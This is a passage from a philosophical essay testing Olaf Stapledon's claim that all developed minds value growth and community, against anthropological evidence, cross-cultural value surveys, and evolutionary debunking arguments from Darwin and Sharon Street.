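Cultural relativists argue that cultures differ in their basic values, so no value is universal. This does not follow, because cultures can differ in many values and still share some, just as they differ in what they eat but all drink water. The argument needs the further premise that cultures differ about growth and community in particular, and only evidence about real societies could support that.

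A relativist needs another premise to show that foreign values are not *binding* on anyone. Something can be good even where nobody values it, so the relativist has to add that a value binds only those whose culture accepts it. But that premise is cultural relativism itself, so the relativist would be assuming the conclusion.

Some differences are also less basic than they look. Suppose one village burns a dead man's tools and the next gives them to his nephews. Both villages are trying to do right by him, even though they seem to disagree about waste. People in the first village burn the tools because they expect him to need them where he has gone.

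Stapledon could reply that his claim covers only developed beings, and that a society that rejects the ideal has not developed far enough. That reply would have been ugly in 1948, because colonial officials had long justified ruling other peoples by calling them undeveloped. To discount a society's testimony fairly, he would have to show that its members understand one another poorly, for example by testing whether they can predict what others will feel. There is no reason to expect whole societies to fail such a test, and villagers who have known each other since birth might well do better than Londoners.

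### Benedict's three peoples

The most famous evidence of cultural diversity comes from *Patterns of Culture* (1934), in which the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict (1887–1948) described the Zuñi of New Mexico, the Kwakiutl of the north-west coast of North America, and the people of Dobu, an island off New Guinea. According to Encyclopedia.com's article on the book, it did more than any other to popularise cultural relativism. Benedict had spent several summers at Zuñi, although the same article states that she did no fieldwork. For Dobu she relied on a monograph by Reo Fortune, and for the north-west coast on the work of her teacher Franz Boas.

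Benedict thought that each culture selects a few of the many possible human purposes and shapes people around them. In her account, the ideal Zuñi man was moderate and dignified, took part in the ceremonies and avoided becoming a leader. A Kwakiutl chief tried to shame his rivals by giving away or destroying more property than they could match. If she was right, the Zuñi valued fellowship but were wary of individuals who stood out, while the chief developed himself at other people's expense, so each culture embraced about half of Stapledon's ideal.

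Dobu is the hardest case. The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *Patterns of Culture* gives Benedict's summary that Dobuan institutions encouraged the ill-will most societies try to reduce, and that virtue consisted in "selecting a victim" to suffer it. Some of this ill-will came from beliefs about facts. Dobuans held that yams wander from garden to garden at night, and that a man with strong spells could lure his neighbours' yams into his own plot. Anyone who believed this would suspect a neighbour with a fine crop.

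Dobuans also trusted some people. A woman, her brother and her children belonged to a group called the *susu*, or "mother's milk", whose members inherited from one another. A married couple lived in the husband's village one year and the wife's the next, and each year the villagers distrusted whichever of them was the outsider. So even the least friendly society in the book had something like community, though only within very small groups. Stapledon would not be satisfied with this, because he wanted community eventually to include everyone.

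In *Anthropology and the Abnormal*, published the same year, Benedict retold Fortune's story about a Dobuan man who was naturally kind and liked to help. His neighbours laughed at him and thought he was crazy. A relativist can cite the neighbours' reaction as evidence. Stapledon can cite the man, although his kindness does not prove that he was more awake than they were. His case still matters because he valued something his culture had taught him to despise. If people can do that, a list of what cultures approve of leaves out some of what people value.

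Benedict admitted in her acknowledgements that she might have carried some interpretations further than the fieldworkers would have. Susanne Kuehling, who later lived on Dobu, gave a much less sinister account of its people in *Dobu* (2005). In her foreword to *Patterns of Culture*, excerpted by Labyrinth Books, the anthropologist Louise Lamphere quotes Benedict's hope that readers would come to appreciate "coexisting and equally valid patterns of life". Even if the original description of Dobu was entirely accurate, no fieldworker could have observed that the patterns were equally valid. That is a judgement, and the kindly man would have had good reason to dispute it.

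### The 1947 Statement on Human Rights

In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing a declaration of human rights, the American Anthropological Association published a warning against it. Melville Herskovits, another student of Boas, wrote the text. Goodale writes in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* that Herskovits first drafted it for a UNESCO survey of opinion on human rights, then revised it for the UN commission that Eleanor Roosevelt chaired.

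Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without just expressing the values of Western Europe and America. He observed that every society has ideas of right and wrong, but that these ideas differ, so people in one society may consider something a right that people in another find anti-social. Englund (2016), in *Human rights*, doubts that this makes him a relativist. Herskovits also complained that colonial governments had overlooked "the hard core of similarities between cultures". Much of his case was historical. Slave owners had written some of the earlier declarations of liberty, and governments that praised freedom had denied it to the people they ruled. He thought those people could hardly be expected to accept their rulers' standards.

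This is a strong objection to letting a few powerful nations write a list of values for everybody, but not to the claim that people share values. Herskovits relied on one such claim. The first principle in the Statement was that individuals realise their personality through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. Culture's role in this would be no reason to respect cultures if it did not matter whether anyone realised their personality. The principle therefore assumes that it is good for human beings everywhere to develop, and that they need other people to do it.

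That sounds much like growth in community, but it is a weaker assumption than Stapledon's ideal. First, "realising one's personality" may mean no more than becoming an adult of the local kind. A boy who learns sorcery from his uncle on Dobu realises his personality through his culture, whether or not he comes to understand his victims any better. Second, people can share a culture without being in community with one another. A slave child can learn a language, songs and a trade from a household that never treats her as a person. The principle also concerns culture as the means by which individuals develop, not whether they should value one another for their own sake.

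Herskovits's demand that everyone respect other cultures raises a separate difficulty for relativists. If a nation of conquerors has always despised its neighbours, it has no duty by its own standards to respect them. Herskovits plainly thought it had this duty, so he needed at least one value that applies even to people whose culture rejects it.

The American Anthropological Association later accepted such a value openly. In its 1999 declaration, it committed itself to the right of people everywhere to realise their humanity fully, which it equated with their capacity for culture. It also accepted a duty to protest when any society denies its own members this opportunity. That puts the development of individuals above the authority of their culture, so the Association would have supported the kindly man on Dobu. Its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) describes all three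 of the Association's statements, including the latest, as products of their time.

Some defenders of universal values have overstated what the UNESCO survey showed. Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him it had proved that the principles of human rights are present in all the world's cultures. In the archives, Goodale found 22 responses beyond the 30 that UNESCO had published, along with letters from people who had declined to take part because they objected to the idea. He finds the theorist's claim implausible. The contributors were a few dozen distinguished people, including Gandhi and Aldous Huxley, and their answers are weak evidence of what everyone else values.

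### Could Robinson Crusoe develop his personality?

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, two months after Stapledon's lecture. Article 29, which Columbia University's *Article 29* reproduces with a commentary, begins with each person's duties to the community, in which "alone the free and full development of his personality ...". This is almost exactly Stapledon's premise that there is no true personality outside true community.

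When a committee of the General Assembly debated the word "alone", the Belgian delegate, Fernand Dehousse, cited Robinson Crusoe as a counterexample. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, answered that Crusoe had tools and books from his ship, which other people had made. Pavlov was right that Crusoe's life on the island depended on society, and Crusoe had also grown up among other people in York. His debt to society could give him duties if he got home, but like the lighthouse keeper, he could owe others a great deal without valuing community for its own sake.

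Dehousse accepted that people have duties. According to Scoop's *30 Articles of the UDHR*, he described the opening paragraph of Article 29 as a sort of contract between the individual and the community, with a fair exchange of benefits. By Stapledon's standards, this is the relation between a merchant and a reliable supplier. Others may have read the same paragraph as describing fellowship, which would help explain why governments with such different politics all accepted it.

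No state voted against the Declaration, and eight abstained. This is weak evidence of what people valued, because governments cast the votes and hundreds of millions of people lived in colonies that had no vote.

### Wong's middle position

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), the American philosopher David Wong defends what he calls pluralistic relativism, the view that there is more than one true morality but that human nature and circumstances rule many moralities out. According to Christopher Gowans's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Wong holds that moralities exist to sustain cooperation and to help individuals flourish. Human beings everywhere have physical and social needs and are partly selfish and partly altruistic, so any morality that serves these purposes must allow for these facts, for example by requiring people to return good for good, because nobody can count on pure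 altruism. But several moralities could meet this standard, and each group has to settle its own priorities among them.

Wong thinks many moral disagreements are between people who hold the same values but rank them differently. Suppose a young woman wins a place at a distant university just as her father becomes ill. One culture would urge her to go and another to stay, but her relatives in either would agree that her education and her father both matter. Such disagreement doesn't count against Stapledon's two values, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks there is one correct way to combine them.

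Part of Wong's argument resembles Stapledon's. Wong argues that people need "effective agency", the ability to set clear priorities among their aims and act with a reasonable chance of achieving them. This ability depends on self-esteem and a stable sense of who one is, which people acquire largely from those who care for them in childhood. He concludes that any adequate morality must protect relationships like those in a family. If people really made a virtue of choosing victims, their morality would presumably fail Wong's test, and he could deny that all patterns of life are equally valid without appealing to the standards of his own society.

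But someone can be an effective agent without growing. Rawls's man who counts blades of grass knows what he wants and is very likely to get it. In this argument, Wong also defends community because it supports agency, and he requires only that human beings in general can be moved by an adequate morality, not that every individual is. He thinks that some ways of flourishing involve commitment to morality and others do not. Most importantly, Wong bases the limits on facts about human beings. A species that could look after itself from birth would not need families to produce effective agents, so his argument gives us no reason to expect that its morality would protect families.

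Gowans points out that someone who believes in a single true morality can accept the same facts. The rule "Look after your parents" might require a daughter to share her house with them in one country, and to telephone them twice a week in another where the state pays for nurses. He also asks which group's norms apply to people who belong to several, such as a Confucian family in the United States. Both criticisms have force, but neither affects the limits Wong places on all human moralities, which are the part of his theory that a defender of Stapledon would want to keep.

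### What people in 63 nations put first

Researchers can study whether cultures disagree about growth and community. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used a questionnaire on which people rate values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for a value opposed to their principles to 7 for one of supreme importance. They grouped the answers into ten types of value. Benevolence includes helping, forgiving and being loyal to people one is close to. Universalism covers social justice, equality and broad-mindedness, and extends to strangers. Self-direction covers independent thought, exploration and creativity.

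The data came from 63 nations. They covered representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, or from regions within them, as well as about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. The table gives the average order of importance in each group.

| Type of value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
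| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 2 (tied) | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 2 (tied) | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Because an average can hide a lot of disagreement, Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation's ratings with the average of the others. A correlation of 1 would mean that a nation's ratings rose and fell exactly with that average, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated to it. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the adult samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. These correlations are very high, but with only ten types of value to compare, the low rating that nearly everyone gave to power raises them considerably.

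Schwartz and Bardi link the results to a psychological theory in which relatedness, community, autonomy and personal growth are basic needs. They suggest that benevolence expresses the first two needs and self-direction the other two. If so, both halves of Stapledon's ideal rank near the top of the list in most of the world, and the premise that cultures disagree about them looks mostly false.

The main exception came from Africa. Samples of black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. African students' ratings had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the international average. Squared, that means the two sets of ratings shared about 53 per cent of their variation, compared with about 85 per cent for the adult samples. The answers from a few of these groups were also less reliable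 than the rest. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that household size explains the difference, though they hadn't tested this. Households in the African samples averaged more than ten people. When that many people share a small house, they have to follow rules, and children have little privacy in which to develop their own opinions.

American students were unusual in a different way. They ranked benevolence first, like most people, but universalism seventh, far below the international norm. They cared about friends and family but gave the welfare of strangers much less weight than students elsewhere did. Stapledon thought someone who knows love in his own life may go on to want community everywhere, but these students had apparently not done so.

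The survey also measured something less demanding than Stapledon's ideal. Someone can work all their life for their family's benefit without wondering what any of them feels, or think for themselves for sixty years and end with the opinions they began with. People rated how important each value was to them, which does not show whether they wanted it for its own sake. There is some evidence that the ratings weren't just lip service, since they were related to how people voted and whether they cooperated.

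An average cannot establish a claim about everyone. Benevolence could rank first on average in all 63 nations even if one person in fifty in each nation cared for nobody. Stapledon's universal claim covers those people too, unless he can show that they are not fully awake.

### Is cooperation good everywhere?

Questionnaires rarely reach smaller societies, so other researchers have looked at what anthropologists wrote about them. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

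They took 60 societies that earlier scholars had selected to represent the world's regions, including the Maasai and the Highland Scots, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all, looking for any sign that people considered one of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third reader, who did not know what the study was meant to show, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers agreed only moderately at first, but discussed their differences until they agreed completely.

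The researchers had 962 observations, and in 961 of them people approved of the behaviour. They found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping relatives in 47, helping the group in 44 and reciprocity in 43. Respect for superiors appeared in 35, bravery in 32 and fair division in only 9. The missing cases are probably gaps in the records, since the researchers found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about.

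The one exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly, because it showed they feared no one. Curry and colleagues attribute this to boldness outweighing property. Their theory allows for this, since it predicts that people will condemn cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation. That reasoning is reasonable when someone informs on a gang of loyal thieves, but it could also be used to explain away every awkward case, much as Stapledon could use perversion. In a comment printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count as evidence against the theory, and whether communities of anarchists who reject deference refute it or can be set aside.

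In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Oliver Scott Curry extended the search to 256 societies. They used a computer to count words associated with each of the seven values, and checked the counts against the earlier readings. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living. Counting words is faster than reading, but it makes it harder to tell whether a writer is reporting the villagers' praise or adding his own.

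Both studies are limited by flaws in their records. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps, sample cultures unevenly and use outdated categories. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* adds that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity, which are a large part of morality in many places.

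Still, the results are strong evidence against a relativist who thinks there is no pattern at all in what people admire. They support Stapledon less, because people can do most of the seven behaviours without caring about others as persons. A tenant can respect his landlord's property, bow to him and pay on time while hating him. Helping the group included favouring its members and going to war for it, which is the restricted fellowship of Stapledon's invaders in *Star Maker*. The readers also found plenty of praise for generosity, which may be nearer to what Stapledon meant by community, but they left it out because they often couldn't tell whether the generosity was towards relatives, neighbours or people in general. The studies provide no evidence about personal growth, since none of the seven behaviours requires it.

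### What people want and what does them good

A person may benefit from something he does not value. Many people boast about how little they sleep, but the lack of sleep still makes them forgetful and bad-tempered. So even if some cultures attach little importance to either, their members might still be worse off without growth or community.

Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested something like this in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015). They asked 1,051 people in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru, with an average age of 20, how far their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were being met, how much they wanted them met, and how well they were doing. Autonomy here means acting willingly, not acting alone, so a daughter who gladly follows her mother's advice has it. In all four countries, people were doing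 better on average when each need was more fully met, and frustration of each need went with doing worse. The relation did not depend on how strongly people said they wanted these needs met.

If this is right, relatedness is good for people who are not especially keen on it. That gives some support to the claim that human beings *ought* to value community, or at least have a reason to, but not to the claim that they *do* value it, because the people who wanted it least seemed to benefit as much as the others. The study also compared people at a single time, so it can't rule out that happier people find it easier to make friends. It tells us little about the lighthouse keeper, since the participants were students of about twenty, few of whom are likely to have lived in isolation.

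Competence overlaps with growth but is not the same, since someone can feel competent at a job in which he stopped learning years ago. Personal growth therefore needs its own measure, and critics have raised a relativist objection to the best-known one.

### Is personal growth a Western ideal?

The American psychologist Carol Ryff developed a questionnaire in 1989 that divides psychological well-being into six parts: autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, good relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. People score highly on personal growth if they feel they are still developing, welcome new experiences and see themselves realising their potential.

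In *Situating Psychological Well-Being* (1999), John Christopher argued that theories and measures of this kind, including Ryff's, rest on Western individualism. They assume a particular view of the self and what is good for it, but psychologists present the results as facts about human health. The objection to the personal growth scale is that it assumes each person has a private potential that they must discover and express. A grandmother in a farming village may think that a good life means doing properly what her own grandmother did. She would get a low score, and a psychologist might conclude that something was wrong with her.

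Some evidence fits this criticism. Ryff (1995) reported that Americans in midlife rated themselves highest on personal growth, while South Koreans rated themselves highest on good relations with others and lowest on self-acceptance and personal growth. The Koreans may have valued growth less, or they may have valued it just as much but been more modest about what they had achieved. People use the scale to rate their own lives, so it cannot distinguish someone who does not want to grow from someone who wants to and feels they have failed. The Americans also rated themselves lowest on autonomy, which is surprising if the questionnaire simply favors individualists.

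A defender of Ryff can also say that an ideal's origin does not settle how widely it applies. Her sources were mostly Western, from Aristotle to modern psychotherapists, but they might have noticed something true about people everywhere. This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the ideal because of its origins, but it doesn't answer Christopher's complaint about using the ideal to measure people who have never accepted it. Answering that complaint requires evidence that these people also recognise growth as good when it is described in their own terms.

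How much the objection damages Stapledon's view depends on how much individualism his account of growth contains. A person can come to perceive more finely, understand other people more accurately and have more fitting feelings without expressing a unique inner self. The grandmother may have done all of this. She may tell from a neighbour's walk that he has quarrelled with his wife, and know not to mention it. If she values getting better at this, she values personal growth, whatever she scores on Ryff's scale.

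### Self-cultivation and ubuntu

Confucian writers describe growth in this way. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a humane person who wants to establish himself helps to establish others. The *Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic, says that people who wished to govern a state well first put their families in order, and before that cultivated themselves. Cultivation involved study, ritual and honest examination of one's own conduct, and it was never finished. People cultivated themselves as sons, sisters or ministers, so growth and community were hardly separate.

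This Confucian ideal is probably the closest any large tradition has come to Stapledon's. But Confucians thought that people should care most for their parents and progressively less for those further away, whereas Stapledon distrusted any prejudice in favour of one's own family. Stapledon also wanted the members of a community to be as diverse as possible. Confucianism allows a son more individuality than Western critics often suppose, but his teacher would not have approved of his becoming a hermit.

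The *Analects* tells of two men who had withdrawn from a corrupt world to farm, and who urged one of Confucius's disciples to join them. Confucius replied that he could not live with birds and beasts, and asked whom he should associate with if not other people. Both views survived, and Chinese poets continued to admire recluses for two thousand years.

In southern Africa, the word *ubuntu*, roughly "humanity", names an ideal that people often explain by saying that a person is a person through other persons. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984) that in African thought, people achieve personhood. In his view, a newborn is not yet fully a person, and individuals become more so as they take on obligations to others over a lifetime, though they can fail. This is very close to Stapledon's view of personality. The Ghanaian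 philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti gave the community too large a role, since a person can reason and choose, and may judge that the community is wrong.

If Menkiti is right about how people think, growth could matter a great deal to someone who gives self-direction a low rating. She might want to become a fuller person and believe she will do so by carrying out her duties rather than by exploring on her own. The African results in Schwartz and Bardi's survey would then show less about growth than they seem to. But philosophers' accounts of a tradition are not evidence about what a student in Kampala wants, and the households that put conformity first may have done so only because they needed obedience.

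### Hermits and renunciants

Hermits are harder to reconcile with Stapledon's ideal, and many religious traditions have honoured them. Some fit it better than they first appear to. According to his biographer Athanasius, Antony of Egypt shut himself in an abandoned fort for about twenty years, then came out and spent much of his time teaching and comforting visitors. Stapledon said only that awakened beings could not *permanently* seek quite different values, so a long retreat that ends in service to others is consistent with his claim.

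The *paccekabuddha* in Buddhist tradition is a harder case, because this figure reaches awakening without a teacher and founds no community of followers. An early Buddhist poem traditionally associated with such people advises the reader to wander alone like a rhinoceros unless they find a wise companion. It also recommends kindness towards all beings, so its hermit, like the rich man who sends money to strangers, cares about others without wanting to live among them.

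Mahayana Buddhists usually have a different ideal, the bodhisattva, who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. Gowans uses it to challenge Wong's belief that self-interest is a fixed part of human nature, since Mahayana Buddhists hold that anyone can overcome it through training and meditation. Stapledon would have admired the bodhisattva's compassion, but his community consists of distinct persons who value one another's differences. According to the teaching that Gowans describes, meditation reveals that we are not really distinct selves. A mind that had come to see itself this way might regard personality-in-community as a useful stage on the way to something better. Mahayana Buddhists also claim to be awake, and Stapledon couldn't dismiss them as lacking compassion.

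Not all hermits withdraw for religious reasons. In 1986 Christopher Knight, aged twenty, walked into the woods in Maine and lived there alone for 27 years, surviving on food he stole from holiday cabins. He told the journalist Michael Finkel, who wrote about him for *GQ* in 2014, that solitude had sharpened his perception. But when he turned that perception on himself, he said, he lost his identity, because there was no audience to perform for. This is more or less what Mead would have predicted, and it suggests that Knight's personality did need other people, though he described losing his identity as freedom.

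He seems to have valued one kind of growth and to have had no use for community. A psychologist might explain this by his temperament, and his burglaries show that he paid little attention to how the cabin owners felt, so his case may be poor evidence for the value of solitude. People like him are also very rare. But one clear case of a lucid, long-term hermit would refute the claim that all awakened human beings want community, whatever surveys found on average.

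### What human agreement can show about other minds

The cross-cultural evidence supports a claim about people in general better than a claim about every person. Nearly everywhere, people value close relationships and praise those who help others. The evidence about growth is thinner, partly because researchers have measured it as self-direction or self-expression, which are only some of its forms. Still, the evidence as a whole is enough to reject the suggestion that Stapledon's ideal is just a Western taste. Agreement across cultures is weakest about strangers, whom Stapledon most wanted to include.

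Agreement among humans is much weaker evidence about beings elsewhere. Anthropologists who compare societies worry about Galton's problem: two neighbouring peoples may share a custom because one copied it from the other, so they should not count as two independent cases. Curry and colleagues chose their 60 societies partly to reduce this problem, but the same problem applies on a larger scale to a claim about all minds. All 60 societies consist of humans, who share ancestors and begin life as helpless infants, and that inheritance might explain the agreement even if nothing about consciousness required it.

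Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the claim that every awakened mind values community. If the claim is true, she thinks human cultures are 95 per cent likely to agree about community. If it is false, she still thinks they are 80 per cent likely to agree, because humans are so alike. When she learns that they do agree, the odds become 95 to 80, and her confidence rises to about 54 per cent. If she had learned that they disagreed, the odds would have been 5 to 20, and her confidence would have fallen to 20 per cent. Human agreement therefore supports Stapledon's claim only slightly, although disagreement would have counted heavily against it.

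Studying more countries would add little evidence, because their people have the same ancestors as the people of the sixty-three already studied. Better evidence would have to come from minds with a different history.

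## The objection from anthropocentrism

Nobody has met a mind from another planet, so Stapledon had only human minds to reason from. Anthropocentrism means treating features of human minds as features of every mind, and his 1948 lecture is open to this objection. He made his claim about "humanly or superhumanly developed" beings, meaning those who have reached or passed the level of awareness that "man at his best" precariously attains. This ranks all minds on a single scale, with every greater mind above humans.

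Evolution gives little reason to expect all species to develop through the same stages. Bats, for example, are not evolving into dogs. If minds branch as bodies do, a species might become far more intelligent than we are without ever developing anything like human friendship. Judging its development by its capacity for friendship would then be as misleading as judging a dolphin's by how fast it runs.

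His fiction has drawn a similar complaint. According to *The Earth is My Footstool*, none of the superhuman beings or alien worlds in his novels is beyond human comprehension, and all of them can eventually join humanity in a single communal mind. The study concedes that this universe of variations on one theme "may seem to recycle human solipsism".

An ideal found in human experience may still apply to other beings. People first studied gravity by dropping things on Earth, and it works elsewhere too. But Newton could check his law against the motion of the moon, while Stapledon had no comparable way to test his ideal beyond human beings. In the lecture, he compared human beings, in their thought, art and personal sensibility, to a clumsy flying lizard that had not yet become a bird. He also described them as the most complex, integrated and versatile organisms on Earth. An explorer could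 look for those three qualities in an alien without knowing whether it had friends, so they would make a fairer measure of development than likeness to a good human being. Using them would leave open whether complex, versatile minds value community.

### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin considered it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. Such an animal enjoys the company of its fellows and feels some sympathy with them. As its mind develops, it keeps recalling what it has done, including times when a brief desire such as hunger overcame its ever-present social instinct. An intelligent wolf that had eaten its sister's share, for example, would no longer be hungry and would find the hunger hard to remember vividly, but its social instinct would still be unsatisfied.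 Language then allows the community to express its wishes, and habit strengthens each member's obedience to them.

Up to this point, Darwin could be an ally of Stapledon. But Darwin did not think that every such animal would acquire the same conscience as ours. If people lived under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. (He wrote of people "reared" under these conditions, which cannot be quite right. A girl brought up in a hive would presumably still love her brother, and it would take many generations of natural selection to change that.)

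The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution to the population problem, which is more or less what Stapledon would have said. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. His answer shows that human intelligence does not guarantee mildness. But Sidgwick was talking about a *superior* bee, and Stapledon could add that a bee who fully understood what the drone was about to lose would spare him. That argument depends on the premise that awareness of others' needs leads to caring about them, which Darwin's example neither proves nor disproves.

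The writer Frances Power Cobbe was more hostile. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, she rebuked Darwin for making the bees' brutality moral, and *The Times* condemned his theory for undermining the foundations of social order. Darwin answered that the bees had acquired these instincts for the good of the community.

His answer makes the bees a problem for Stapledon, who opposed any society that treated its members as cells of one body. An intelligent, thoughtful bee might be entirely devoted to the hive and value cooperation more than most people do, yet regard each bee as replaceable and not value her brothers as persons. She could find Stapledon's objection sentimental.

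Darwin's proposition also covers only social animals. He thought that natural selection had made company pleasant for animals that benefited from living together, because those that cared least for their comrades died in greater numbers. He supposed that lions and tigers sympathise only with their own young. An animal that did better alone would not evolve to enjoy company, so it could not develop a conscience in the way he described.

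### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street has used imagined people with strange but coherent values, such as a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, to question whether any values are independent of the creatures who hold them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People nearly everywhere think instead that they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should help those who help them.

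People partly learn such judgements from others, so selection cannot have acted on them directly. Street suggests that it acted on older, wordless tendencies that we share with other animals. A chimpanzee, for example, feels that being groomed by another calls for a favour in return. We can overrule these tendencies on reflection, but she thinks that if they had been very different, our considered judgements would have been too. Had we evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they had to kill another man's children, and the mothers would not hold it against them. Had we evolved more like social insects, we might care about our own survival only as far as it was useful to everyone else. She stresses that the evolutionary story is speculative and that her argument depends on it being roughly right.

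Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever attitudes anyone has, even after full reflection. A realist has to say whether natural selection had anything to do with these truths. If it didn't, Street argues, then relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat; we might arrive, but only by luck. If it did, the realist will presumably say that our ancestors benefited from being able to perceive truths about value. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who believed they should feed their children left more descendants because they fed them, whether or not the belief was true. Her explanation is simpler, and it also accounts for the tendency to favour one's own group. Many people now regard that tendency as a mistake, so a realist can hardly say that our ancestors acquired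 it by perceiving that outsiders matter less.

Stapledon could answer that a lucid mind can stand back from the values it inherited. Street considers this answer and rejects it because people who reflect on their values test some of them against others, and evolution has also influenced the ones they use as tests. For example, a highly reflective descendant of lions might notice that she excuses males who kill cubs and wonder whether she should. She would then consult her sense of what mothers owe their young, which she also inherited from lions. After years of honest thought, she may conclude that the custom is sad but proper.

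Stapledon left it unclear whether the judgment of lucid minds makes the ideal good or only indicates that it is. If it makes the ideal good, he is not a realist in Street's sense, so her dilemma doesn't apply to him. But then he has no reason to expect the lioness and the saint to agree, since they start with different values. If the judgment only indicates what is good, he has to explain how creatures shaped by selection came to judge it reliably. These problems weaken the testimony he used to support the ideal, but they don't show that the ideal is mistaken.

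### What a realist can save

Most of the tendencies on Street's list favour one's own side, so selection is not the most obvious source of Stapledon's ideal of feeling without prejudice. *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (Shafer-Landau, 2012) considers a similar reply. Some convictions, such as compassion for vulnerable strangers and concern for distant peoples, do not seem at all useful for reproduction. If they have another origin, we could use them to check the values that evolution did give us.

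Shafer-Landau admits that evolution may have produced these convictions indirectly, which weakens this reply. People evolved a liking for sweet things when sugar was scarce, and that liking now leads them to eat too much of it. Similarly, tenderness that evolved towards our own babies might extend to kittens and strangers' babies. He also points out that nobody knows that people hold their more useful moral beliefs *because* they are useful. Both sides have little evidence of how these beliefs arose.

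De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, also defend objective ethics against Street, drawing on Sidgwick. They argue that reason supports universal benevolence over self-interest. *Evolution and impartiality* reads them as arguing that evolution discredits moral views favouring oneself or one's own circle but cannot threaten universal benevolence. This would suit Stapledon well, since a lucid being of any species could then discard its local prejudices and be left with concern for all.

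*Evolution and impartiality* argues that the strategy defeats itself. Evolution can explain our conviction that suffering is bad at least as easily as our partiality to our children. If the explanation discredits the partiality, it discredits the conviction too, and a benevolent person would no longer know what to protect anyone from. If the conviction is justified despite its evolutionary explanation, then such an explanation is not enough to discredit partiality either. Crisp (2025) returns to the debate in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, and argues that self-interested reasons have another weakness, because they depend on assumptions about personal identity. But even if the strategy succeeded completely, it would not establish Stapledon's conclusion, because a man who sends money to strangers and never wants to hear from them may be perfectly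 benevolent.

Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that if pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it and pain is usually bad, then our beliefs about value are largely true, although nobody evolved a special ability to perceive such truths. Evolution caused our ancestors to enjoy food, sex and their children's welfare because pursuing these things helped them to reproduce. If pleasure is usually good, making these things pleasant also made them good, and people who enjoyed them came to believe that they were good. Skarsaune grants that if pleasure is not usually good, many or most of our beliefs about value are probably false, but thinks that everyone should accept this. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, had proposed a similar harmony between our beliefs and the truth. According to Skarsaune, Enoch's version assumes that survival is good.

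This is a promising defence of realism, but even if realism is true, Stapledon could be wrong about what other minds would want. If evolution had made solitude delightful to some species, solitude would usually be good for its members, and they would be right to think so. On this defence, each species is a fairly good judge of its own pleasures, but we have no reason to expect different species to find the same things good.

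*Moral Lottery* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, suggests that a realist assess an alien species by looking at what its members do, rather than asking in the abstract whether its history made it reliable. If they seem sympathetic and care about the wellbeing of other sentient creatures, we can be reasonably confident that they are on the right track. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to trust them, but it can't be used to support the universality claim. We would be counting aliens as good judges because they agreed with us, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that our values are universal.

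### Senses in common

The audience at the lecture raised some of these worries in a more practical form. Besides R. A. Smith's doubt about kinship with beings with strange bodies, someone asked what would happen if humans met a race at about the same level of culture, and which would pickle the other. A more serious question was whether humans and aliens with entirely different senses might be as unable to understand each other as the characters in H. G. Wells's story *The Country of the Blind* (1904).

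In H. G. Wells's "The Country of the Blind", a mountaineer called Nunez falls into a valley where everyone has been blind for generations. He expects to rule them, but they decide that his talk of seeing is a delusion. A doctor offers to cure him by removing his eyes, which the doctor believes are irritating his brain.

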